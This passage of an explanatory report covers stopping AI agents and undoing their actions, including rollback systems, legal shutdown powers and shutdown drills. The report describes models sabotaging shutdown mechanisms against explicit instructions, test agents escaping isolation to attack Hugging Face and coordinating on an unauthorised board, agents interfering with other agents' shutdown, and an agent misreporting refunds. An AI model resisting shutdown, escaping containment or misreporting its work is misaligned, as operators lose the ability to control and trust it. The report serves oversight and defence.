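*Atomix* (2026) describes a program between the agent and its tools that groups related actions into a transaction. Each action comes with the name of the resource it affects, an idempotency key and, optionally, a handler for releasing or compensating for it. Atomix settles a transaction only when no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive. The shop could use this to hold back a confirmation email until the rest of the order had settled.

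If the shop treats its whole payment account as one resource, a single charge that might still arrive could hold up every later order. Treating each order as a separate resource limits the delay to the order that charge belongs to.

STRATUS, a system whose agents repair faults in cloud services, has a separate undo agent. According to Kang and colleagues, it saves a checkpoint for each limited batch of repairs and keeps a stack of the actions taken. Whether STRATUS keeps the batch or the undo agent reverses it depends on a measure of the fault's severity. Checkpoints suit a server's configuration better than a shop's orders, because a checkpoint of the shop's system does not include the customer's bank account.

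The last column of the table is an inference from each system's design.

| System | Who writes the compensation | Who runs it | After the operator disconnects the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | a model, while planning the task | the program made from the plan | works only if that program keeps its own connection and keys |
| RAC | a developer or tool maker, otherwise a model | a recovery program | works if the program and its log are on a separate machine with access to the tools |
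| Atomix | whoever connects the tool | a program between agent and tools | works if the cut is between the agent and that program |
| STRATUS | the system derives it from checkpoints and recorded actions | an undo agent | works only if the undo agent keeps its access |

For a shutdown, the location of the compensation therefore matters more than whether a fixed program or a language model runs it. Neither RAC's fixed recovery program nor a language model can compensate for actions on outside systems from a machine that the shop has just isolated.

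### Tests of RAC and SagaLLM

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and an ordinary LangGraph agent. They tested a modified version of SagaLLM because its published code failed when they ran it and its developers didn't reply. The results may therefore understate what the original system can do.

In the τ²-bench tests, an agent succeeded if it either completed the task or declined it without leaving side effects. On the airline tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97% of runs, compared with 82% for the ordinary agent. On the telecoms tasks, SagaLLM succeeded in 100% of runs and RAC in 99%, but SagaLLM completed the task in only 2% of runs, compared with 99% for RAC. RAC also used more computation on the telecoms tasks, about 176,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task compared with 100,000.

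Perera and colleagues then added three tasks with faults that the instructions didn't mention. The table gives the number of successes in three runs, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with the more advanced GPT-5.4.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a machine fails temporarily | 0, then 0 | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 |
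| a machine fails permanently | 0, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 2, then 0 | 3, then 3 |
| a third flight booking fails, so the agent must cancel the first two | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 2, then 0 |

The flight task most resembles the shop's problem, and no system succeeded at it with the stronger model. Three runs are too few to rank the systems or to conclude that a stronger model makes recovery worse, but they give no reason to expect that better models alone will solve the problem.

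In this test, RAC used a model to find the compensations and the information they needed. Perera and colleagues also tried compensations that people specified by hand, but they report no such run for the flight task. Such a run would help show whether RAC failed because the model chose badly or for some other reason.

SagaLLM had a different problem with the permanent machine failure. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on its planning, it made ten new plans, ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before it stopped. If each compensation had been a refund with a 0.50 euro fee, the fees would have totalled about 17,000 euros. Any program that compensates automatically needs a limit on how many actions it may take.

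Few researchers have studied recovery. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works for their survey and found that only 27, or about 6%, offer any way to roll back decisions that depended on an agent's stored state. None reports how often recovery succeeds after that state has become corrupted, or what resources it takes. The survey doesn't cover every relevant work, and it includes many works on memory that have little to do with refunds. But they deliberately searched for work on rollback, so they probably didn't miss a large body of it.

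### Actions interrupted partway

An abrupt stop can also leave a single action half finished, for example if a database has created only some of the tables in an update. Sah and colleagues included this case in UndoBench, their October 2026 benchmark of 36 simulated workflows in eight areas, including payments, databases and messaging. They kept 12 of the workflows for the final tests. They ran every task twice under the same conditions, once with a fault and once without, which let them distinguish agents that couldn't do the task from agents that could do it but couldn't recover.

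In the main experiment, two small Llama models completed 84% of the tasks when no fault occurred. When a change went through but the reply was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the cases where the fault-free run had succeeded. The gap was wider for two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which completed 79% of tasks when no fault occurred but recovered in about 21% of cases when they only retried. Adding idempotency keys raised recovery to only 33%, because many of the simulated services ignored the keys. When Sah and colleagues made every service honour them, recovery rose to 97%.

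Idempotency keys did not help when the fault occurred partway through a change. The table shows the commercial models' recovery rates on the four workflows in which Sah and colleagues could simulate all three fault timings.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
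| local record of changes | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

The 26% in the last row came entirely from one workflow, a software deployment. The checking program found that the new version was already running, so it skipped the repeated deployment and moved the users over. In a workflow using the version-control program Git, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked every further command, and the checking program had no step for removing it. A checking program therefore needs repair actions as well as a way to find out what happened.

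Sah and colleagues did not test sagas across the benchmark, because the agents had no list of reversing actions. They also didn't test faults during a compensation. The zeros in the table therefore show what happens without compensation and don't measure how well it would have worked. They give the shop a reason to write the repair steps for half-finished actions before anyone has to interrupt the agent.

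### Should the agent plan its own repair?

There is a case for letting the agent work out how to reverse or compensate for its own actions. It has the history of the task and can respond to situations that no developer expected. Writing compensations by hand also takes work, and people make mistakes in them too.

Whatever caused the original error can also cause an error in the correction. Suppose 26 customers each paid 80 euros for an item that should have cost 65, and the shop gives the agent a corrected price list and tells it to refund the orders. If the agent looks up the price instead of the original charge, it refunds each customer 65 euros, leaving them short by 390 euros in total. It may still report that it has refunded every order. A second model with the same records could make the same mistake, so the refund amount has to come from the payment company.

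The agent would also need its connection and its payment key back, which would reverse the shutdown. Restoring them is unacceptable if an attacker controls the agent. Even without an attacker, UndoBench gives little reason to think that agents that are good at their tasks are also good at recovering from faults.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that a policy program outside the agent decide whether to roll back an action or respond in another way. Tallam has tested the core of that program but not the full system with a working agent. Still, the separation is sensible because the agent that caused the harm would not control whether it is reversed.

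A model is more useful while the developers are building the agent. It can suggest a way to compensate for each tool's actions, which people can check and test with small sums. Once the shop has stopped the agent, the closing program can run the tested compensations. Some cases will still be new, such as an email in which the agent promised a customer a free lamp. A model without access to the shop's accounts could draft a reply, and an employee could decide whether the customer gets the lamp.

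## Dividing responsibility between infrastructure and applications

Stopping the order agent and reversing its work takes several organisations. The cloud provider supplies the firewall, a login service issues the tokens, and the payment company and the courier firm hold the records and carry out the cancellations. The shop runs none of these systems, so it needs to know beforehand which part of a stop it can expect each organisation to handle. It can work out much of this from an old principle of network design.

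### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark ask which functions a network should perform and which it should leave to the programs that use it. They argue that the network can't completely provide a function that needs knowledge held by the programs at the two ends, but that it can provide a partial version that makes the programs' work faster.

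Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. A disk fault, a programming error or a crash can damage the file at either end, and the network can damage it in between. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the last kind of damage. The receiving program therefore has to read the copy back from disk, compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and send it back to be compared with the original file's checksum. Once the programs do this, the copy is correct whether or not the network is reliable.

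Relying on the lower layer can cause damage. A network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked data on each hop between its gateway computers, and programmers assumed that this protected the data for the whole journey. But nothing checked the data while it was in a gateway's memory, and one gateway began to swap two bytes there about once in every million bytes. This corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

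The example closest to a shutdown is the delivery receipt that the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, sent back for each message. These receipts were of little use to applications, which need to know whether the receiving computer acted on the message, which delivery doesn't guarantee. Only the receiving application can report whether it acted, by replying "I did it" or "I didn't", as Saltzer and colleagues put it.

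### What this means for a stop

A control panel that lists a blocking rule as active gives the shop the same kind of receipt, one that covers packets and not orders. Only the records of the shop and the receiving systems can show whether an order is complete. Even if a firewall closed every open connection instantly, the shop still wouldn't know whether the six unanswered charges had gone through.

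The firewall is still useful. Saltzer and colleagues consider a network that loses one message in a hundred. If a program sends a whole file and checks it only at the end, the chance that all *n* messages arrive is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 messages and less than one in 20,000 for 1,000. The final check would still catch every error, but a long file would almost never get through, so some repair inside the network is worth having. Similarly, cutting the connection limits how many orders the shop has to settle, even though it settles none of them. Each minute of delay adds about 13 actions that someone has to look up and perhaps reverse.

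The division of responsibility also depends on which systems count as the ends. Saltzer and colleagues argue that the network shouldn't delay speech in a live phone call to repair a damaged packet, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word. When the network is delivering a recorded message, the repair is worthwhile because the listener can't ask and a short delay does no harm. They call the end-to-end argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule.

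Which systems count as the ends in a stop depends on what the shop wants to be sure of. If it wants no further charges, the relevant end is the part of the payment company's system that moves the money, so a fence belongs there. If it wants every customer to have either the goods or the money, the ends include the customer's bank and the warehouse.

### When the application can't be trusted

The end-to-end argument assigns work to the application because the application has the knowledge needed to do it. But a harness with that knowledge may still do the work wrongly if its price list is wrong or an attacker controls it. According to Rickard's *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, Clark returned to the subject in 2000 because the internet had filled with users who might not have others' best interests at heart.

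The 1984 paper's discussion of encryption partly answers how to divide responsibility. Two programs that want privacy should encrypt their own messages, because otherwise the network has to manage their keys and delivers the data unprotected to the receiving computer. But Saltzer and colleagues also see a use for encryption by the network itself, to keep a misbehaving program from deliberately sending information out, which encryption by the programs can't do.

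Cutting off an agent and settling its half-finished orders are likewise separate jobs, and only settling the orders requires knowledge of them. If the shop applied the end-to-end argument to both jobs, the program that had gone wrong would control whether it was stopped.

Some models interfere with a shutdown, which is another reason to keep the control outside the agent. Perez cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages, made most models more likely to resist. The scenarios were artificial, and nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use.

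Perez also points out that a model can resist only through the program that executes its output, and that an operator can stop this program whatever the model generates. This is right as long as the agent can't change the operator's controls. An agent that maintains the shop's cloud servers may have permission to edit firewall rules, and could then remove the rule meant to contain it. Only an account that no agent can use should have permission to change the rules.

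The shop can get most of what it needs to know about the orders from the receiving systems' records instead of the faulty harness. If a fact exists only in the harness, such as a note that a customer has agreed to wait, an employee has to check it with the customer.

### What each party can stop

The table applies this division to five parties. The last column lists what each party needs to tell the shop during a stop. These are not existing legal duties.

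| Party | Can stop | Cannot stop | Should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| model provider | new model output, for one account or for everyone | tool calls the harness already has, or a harness that switches to another model | when it sent the last output, and to which account |
| harness operator | new tool calls, retries and child agents, if the harness still obeys | requests that have left, or a hijacked harness | every action it started, with its idempotency key, and every carrier |
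| network or cloud operator | traffic on its own routes, and the agent's machine | copies of the agent elsewhere, or requests already past the cut | when the last packet passed, and whether open connections have ended |
| identity provider | new tokens and renewals | tokens that receiving systems accept without asking, or actions they have already accepted | which tokens it issued, and when the last one expires |
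| receiving system | any action that hasn't passed its commit point | the agent itself, or its actions on other systems | what it did, what is pending, and since when it has refused the agent's requests |

No single report gives the time at which the agent's effects ended. A request reaches the payment company by some route, and one working cut anywhere on a route closes it, so a route closes at the time of its earliest cut. The agent's effects end only when the last route closes. If *t*(*c*) is the time at which cut *c* takes effect, then:

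*T* = max over all routes of (min of *t*(*c*) over the cuts on that route)

Suppose the firewall blocks the agent's machine at 17:01, but the agent's token works until 17:47, as in the earlier example. The last column adds a fence at the payment company from 17:05, which is checked when the money moves.

| Route to the payment company | Cuts on the route | Closes without a fence | Closes with a fence |
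|---|---|---|---|
| the agent's own machine | firewall, token | 17:01 | 17:01 |
| a copy of the agent on another machine | token | 17:47 | 17:05 |
| a charge held by the proxy | token | 17:47 | 17:05 |

If the shop relied on the firewall alone, it would record the stop as complete at 17:01, which could be wrong by 46 minutes. The fence closes every route to the payment company, including any the shop has forgotten, because they all end there. It doesn't affect the courier firm, so the shop must do a separate calculation for that.

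Something also has to coordinate the cuts. In Tallam's architecture, one program decides on each action based on the whole session, and existing network, identity, endpoint and data controls carry out the decision. When each control decides separately, it has only part of the information. For example, the network control may allow an outgoing message because it has no record that the agent read a confidential file ten minutes earlier.

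Besides allowing or refusing an action, the deciding program can pause it, pass it to a person, change its details, postpone it, roll it back, or reduce the agent's permissions. An action goes ahead only if every control involved confirms that it has done its part. This design is sensible for systems that one organisation runs, but the shop can't give orders to its payment company in the same way, and most of the hard cases in this example involve that company.

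### Two stops in 2026

In summer 2026, a model provider, at one end of the table, stopped far more than anyone had asked for. In another event that summer, a receiving system, at the other end, stopped an attack but could not stop the agents behind it.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the safeguard bypass the government had pointed to.

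The government had the authority to restrict access but needed Anthropic to do it. Anthropic could cut access, but could not restrict exactly the access the government had specified. Neither could know what tasks the models' customers had in progress. If the order agent had used one of these models and had no substitute, it would have stopped without warning, leaving the shop to sort out orders in all five conditions. An operator therefore needs a plan for losing access to its model, even if its agent never misbehaves.

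The second event happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems. The test used about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents found a way out, and about 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents days later.

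A receiving system can thus refuse an action without knowing where it came from, which makes it a good last line of defence. But Hugging Face could protect only itself. The agents could have gone on to another target, and only OpenAI could shut them down. OpenAI had no reason to do so until it learned that they were responsible. Hugging Face, the receiving system in the table, could not report the agents to OpenAI, the harness operator, because nobody knew whose they were. If agents' requests verifiably named their operator, a victim would know whom to contact, although a hijacked or escaped agent may leave the name out.

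Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the harness's interfaces to tools, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath them, and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. In the incident, the agents coordinated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change, so that store was another place to intervene. Closing it would have made it harder for the agents to work together, but each one would have kept running.

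Perez's list of six places to halt an agent doesn't include the receiving system, where Hugging Face stopped the attack. Perez doesn't claim that the list is complete, and treats messages, orders and payments outside the agent's own environment as a blind spot, because a halt at any of the six places doesn't affect them. That is true of completed effects, but a system that has accepted a pending one can often still refuse to carry it out.

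### How often anyone stops a harmful system

In the October 2026 version of *The Law of Stop*, Perez also examines how harmful AI systems stop in practice, using 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. AI played only an incidental part in 187 of them. Of the remaining 1,213 entries, 972 (about 80%) involved no stop.

Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. For example, a security robot at a shopping mall hit a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as "no stop". The other 241 incidents divide as follows.

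| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| a company's or other private organisation's decision | 76 |
| a government agency's or executive order | 58 |
| a court order | 41 |
| a platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| an automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

A kill switch in the narrow sense was therefore the rarest of the five. In most of the stops, an institution decided the system should no longer run.

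For each of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez asks whether one would have been feasible. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 of 35 such cases and authority in only five. Of those 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, so they offer limited support for prioritizing technical controls for software agents. The study provides good evidence about deepfakes and biased risk scores but very little about agents that charge customers.

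### What it means that language models did the coding

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified all 1,400 incidents without access to the other's answers. Perez wrote the questions, set in advance the rules for resolving disagreements, and decided the hard cases.

The models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, and about feasibility in 60%. Some agreement would occur by chance, particularly when "no stop" is nearly always a good guess. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

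κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For whether a stop occurred, kappa was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement. For feasibility, it was 0.32, which implies about 41%. The feasibility answers are therefore considerably less reliable than the answers about stops.

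The 80% figure doesn't depend much on how the disagreements were settled. The fixed rules decided close cases against Perez's argument, and deciding them the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop to about 86%. In the 677 incidents where the models agreed on everything unaided, the share was about 83%.

Shared mistakes are harder to detect. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which both models had agreed and changed the answer in five. The sample was deliberately drawn from the harder cases, so the overall error rate is probably lower than one in five, but agreement between two models doesn't prove that their answer is correct.

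The split between missing authority and missing technology is the weakest of the main results. No agreement figure exists for it, and the instructions required the models to classify harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Claude's explanations cite that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. A reader who thinks the real problem is a lack of reliable filters would reclassify many of these cases as technical gaps.

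It is also hard to distinguish an unused stop from a missing one. If a company could have switched off its own system but no law required it to, one coder might call the stop unused, while another might call it missing because nobody could force the company to use it. In 273 of the 972 incidents, one of the two models coded the stop as unused and the other coded it as missing.

Finally, the database contains only harms and near-harms that somebody reported. If an operator notices a fault and stops an agent before anything happens, the case rarely gets into a public catalogue. The data therefore don't show that four out of five attempts to stop an AI system fail.

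### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in seven. The 40 include 13 US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which has such a requirement. Counting those 13 as one would change the result to seven of 28. Only three of the seven requirements apply to a system in operation, and they come from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam.

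The others apply to a service or someone's use of it. In California, for instance, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the system's labels for AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, normally the company that developed it, must build it so that a human overseer can use a stop button or something similar to make it "come to a halt in a safe state". The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, assigns the overseer, and no public authority can press the button. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed.

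These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit checks, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. The shop's order agent would probably not count as high-risk.

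The Act can also separate the duty from the ability to carry it out. Suppose a lender buys an agent that decides on loans and brands it as the lender's own. The lender then becomes the provider and is responsible for the stop button, while the original developer may still run the model. The developer owes the lender information and technical access, but Perez notes that the Act intends this help for showing that the system meets the rules, not for stopping it. The Act specifies whom each party has to inform, but not the order in which they should act, and it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

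Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (2020) lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" from the people who develop or use the technology or provide the service. The shutdown must be necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Those who receive the request must comply unless they have good cause not to.

This power applies to running systems, but the minister responsible can only recommend that companies build in the means to carry out a request. If a company hasn't done so, the request may achieve nothing. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated organisation behind it, could work in an emergency. The article wouldn't apply to the order agent, because wrong prices don't endanger anyone's life.

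No US federal law specifically gives an authority the power to stop a running AI system, which is why the June order to Anthropic took the form of an export control. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would create that power. The bill was before a House subcommittee in early October.

The bill covers developers above a certain size, measured by computing power and revenue. They would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the technology down. After an incident that meets the bill's definition, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take such steps. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The bill would also require companies to preserve the model and its operating data when they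 are ordered to stop it, which no other US proposal in the survey does.

| Law or bill | Who can start the stop | Layer it reaches | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | the overseer whom the deployer assigns | the AI system, as its provider built it | cloud servers, receiving systems |
| South Korea, Article 60 | the head of any central government agency | the developer, user or service provider | cloud servers, processors, power |
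| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | the developer or provider, or a state agency, after a serious incident | the AI system | cloud servers, processors, power |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | the Secretary of Homeland Security | the model and access to it | cloud and gateway operators, receiving systems |

None of the four requires a payment company or a courier firm to refuse a stopped agent's requests. The Kill Switch Act could take away the order agent's model, but the 12 vans would still arrive at 18:00. The Act's most promising measure is suspending a single pattern of use, because a developer could stop one harmful agent without repeating what happened to every user of Fable 5. This works only if the developer can distinguish that agent's requests from everyone else's.

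### Closing the gaps

Perez proposes that the law require anyone who controls a point where an agent can be halted to maintain a working way to halt it. An agency could then order cloud providers, gateway operators and similar firms to interrupt a specified agent when serious harm is imminent. Each order would name the activity, give reasons, expire after a short period and set the conditions for resuming.

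The end-to-end argument suggests a weakness in having an agency tell a cloud provider to cut off an agent, because the agency knows even less than the provider about the agent's open orders. Perez would therefore require an interruption plan before deployment that binds everyone whose help is needed to stop the agent. Voluntary cooperation has worked before. After the Conficker worm began to spread in 2008, antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. But the group couldn't compel its members to do anything, because they could leave.

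Under another proposal, the law could require receiving systems to delay the irreversible effects of certain actions, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping a deleted file recoverable for a period. This moves the commit point later, so a stop at any layer can prevent more of the agent's effects. A five-minute hold on the order agent's charges would have let the payment company drop up to 67 actions that it had already accepted. It would also make every honest customer wait five minutes. Perez would limit such rules to actions harmful enough to justify the delay, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

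Until such laws exist, the division of duties depends on contracts. A large retailer can negotiate for a fence, a published limit on how late a request may still run, and phone support at night. A small shop has to accept a payment company's standard terms, but it can read each company's documentation before choosing one. If no provider offers a way to refuse late actions, the shop can set a low daily limit on what the agent's account may charge.

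## Testing a shutdown and deciding when to restart

The shop has to try a stop to find out whether it works, because contracts and documentation only state what each provider promises to do. In a shutdown drill, the shop gives the agent realistic work in a test environment, orders it to stop partway through, and checks what happens in the systems the agent was using.

Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, an opinion article about broadband companies, outlines a shutdown drill. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a pending supplier notification and a queued account update, then withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the child tasks ended and the logs recorded all of this.

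### Setting up the drill

The shop could load 40 test orders and use the payment company's test mode, in which no money moves. If the courier firm has no test system, the shop has to write a small program that takes bookings in the firm's place. The shop then adds work that could continue after the agent stops: a child agent that checks addresses, an email in a queue, a label job due in ten minutes, and a failed charge waiting for a retry.

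Before the first drill, the shop should let all of this run without a stop. If a fault would have kept the label job from running anyway, then the job not running after a stop is no evidence that the stop worked. The shop should also run one drill with a deliberately incomplete stop, such as one that leaves the label job switched on, to find out whether the people watching notice.

Drills should issue the stop at different moments, because the difficult moments are brief. The order agent takes an action every 4.5 seconds. If each request is in transit for half a second, a stop at a random time will catch one in transit in about one drill in nine. The shop can test this case more often by having the test software issue the stop when a particular event occurs, such as a charge request leaving the harness. The software can also issue it between the charge and the courier booking, during an approval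 pause, or in the last second before a scheduled job. In a few drills, the proxy should hold a charge and release it 20 minutes after the stop.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a different kind of test, which inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recorded conversation and scores the agent's reply. The agent can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or ask for a check of the request's signature. This measures whether the model cooperates, but the label job could keep running even if the model agreed to stop every time, and the shop could cut off an agent that refused. Some of the shop's drills should therefore use a test agent that ignores the shutdown order.

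The people watching need the receiving systems' logs as well as the agent's process list. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises keeping those logs where the agent can't access them.

### What to measure

In this example, the shop first sets a deadline of 60 seconds after the order to stop. A late effect is one that a receiving system accepts under the agent's authority after that deadline. Refunds and cancellations by the closing program don't count, because that program uses its own keys. The last column shows the results of one invented drill.

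| Measurement | How the shop obtains it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| time from the order to the last accepted effect | latest entry in the receiving systems' logs, minus the time of the order | 10 minutes |
| late effects | entries after the deadline | 1, the label job |
| surviving carriers | a search of every queue, scheduler and booking list after the deadline | 2, the label job and a webhook |
| usable credentials | a harmless request with each of the agent's keys and tokens | 1 of 3, the courier login |
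| unknown outcomes | requests still without an answer after the lookups | 2 |
| unrelated work interrupted | a comparison with the run without a stop | 14 orders that staff were entering by hand |

Without the last measurement, the shop could improve some of the other results by stopping far more than the agent. For example, switching off every computer in the shop would prevent some late effects but also stop the staff's work.

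A queued charge can wait for days, so a shop that stops watching a drill after 15 minutes may miss it. In most drills, the shop can shorten such delays to a few minutes where the software allows it. It should also run a few drills over a whole weekend with the real settings.

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, warns against letting an average hide occasional delays beyond a critical deadline. Suppose the agent's last effect comes four seconds after the stop order in 59 drills, but 47 minutes after it in the sixtieth because a token was still valid. The average is 51 seconds, which meets the shop's deadline despite the one serious failure. The shop should report the slowest result and the number of drills that missed the deadline.

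A drill that starts with the instruction to stop also leaves out the time before anyone gives it. Eurasia Review recommends timing the whole response, from detecting the problem through deciding and intervening to confirming the result. The part before the instruction can be by far the longest. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that a made-up tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Eurasia Review reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test in July 2026, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the order agent can take 800 actions in that time. The shop could occasionally put a wrong price into the test system without telling the staff on duty, and measure how long they take to stop the agent.

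### Coordinated shutdown in "Safe AI Evaluation"

A shutdown drill is easier to pass if developers plan for a stop when they build the agent's surroundings. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposes a design for organisations that test advanced AI models before release.

The test environment records all the work each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks, and the permissions used for that work. The agents can't change these records. When a stopping condition is met, a shutdown controller looks up the related work, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. It also disables saved instructions and configuration changes that could restart the work. The shutdown covers both the agents under test and those that help run the test.

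Lu also considers work that starts *because* the agent stops. For example, a program may wait for a regular signal from the agent and begin a task when the signal ends. The controller has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If the agent provides a service that must continue, such as the shop's fraud check, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

After the shutdown, a separate verifier checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Neither the agents nor the software that carried out the shutdown can change the verifier's criteria or evidence. The verifier records what it checked and what it couldn't resolve, and people use these findings to decide whether testing can resume. In an emergency, verification happens after the stop and must not delay it.

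Lu says that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so the controller may interrupt unrelated tasks. Lu also says that a successful verification confirms only the conditions the verifier checked, and that the controller can stop only what the organisation still controls and can't necessarily undo a change in another organisation's system.

Lu reports no test of the design, so readers can judge it only by its reasoning. The reasoning is good, but much depends on where the verifier gets its list of things to check. If the verifier uses only the controller's records, both will miss any task that nobody recorded. In the shop, the verifier should download the courier firm's full list of collections and look for bookings missing from the records. A drill with a deliberately unrecorded booking would show whether the verifier does this.

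### Drills before an agent gets access

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, published in November 2026, proposes that any organisation considering AI agents, particularly in national security or critical infrastructure, require them to pass a "stand-down drill" before giving them access to its systems. After the order to stand down, the organisation checks that the agent has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system.

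The proposal requires agents that will work together to take the drill together, because tests of single agents can miss what they do as a group. Its main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face in July, in which OpenAI's supposedly separate agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. Another reason is a study of 17 models, described in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, in which agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

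Agents can also defeat a stop without such interference. Suppose the order agent passes difficult addresses to a second agent, which finds the correct address and books the courier. Each agent passes a shutdown drill when tested alone. But when the shop stops only the order agent, the second agent still has three addresses in its inbox and books three vans. A shop with five agents should run drills that stop each one while the other four continue, as well as drills that stop all five.

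A drill held before the agent gets access to the live systems can only run in a test environment, so passing it is no evidence about the real courier firm. Matthew Rogers of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, made a similar point about isolating power plants and other critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*, he said that short, isolated tests can suggest that everything works, but that operators don't know until they test the whole system for real. The shop could follow the first drill with one on the live systems, using a few staff orders for one-euro items and real courier bookings that it can cancel.

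Shutdown tests also need to be repeated. Eurasia Review calls for a reassessment after a new model, an added tool, a wider permission or a change in how agents delegate work. An executive order that California's governor issued on 18 September asks for recommendations on emergency shutdowns for the most advanced models, with ongoing independent verification that the shutdowns work, Financial Express reports.

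### What 60 clean drills prove

Suppose the shop runs 60 drills and finds no late effect in any of them. Let *p* be the probability that a drill under the same conditions produces at least one late effect. If the drills are independent, the probability that all 60 are clean is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this good would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

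After 60 clean drills, meaning drills with no late effects, the shop can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one stop in 20 fails under the tested conditions, but not that the stop always works. For *n* clean drills, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 clean drills. If one of the 60 drills has a late effect, the bound rises from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

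The figure applies to the mix of conditions in the drills. Suppose the shop gave the stop order at five different moments, 12 times each. It then has only 12 clean drills for any one moment, such as the half-second after a charge is sent, and the bound for that moment is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%. If most real stops come at that moment, 22% is the relevant figure.

If the shop has never tested a stop under a given condition, the upper bound on the chance that the stop fails under that condition is 100%. Sixty drills run while the payment company was working give no evidence about a stop during an outage at that company, and neither would more drills of the same kind. An attacker makes this worse by looking for a condition that the shop didn't test.

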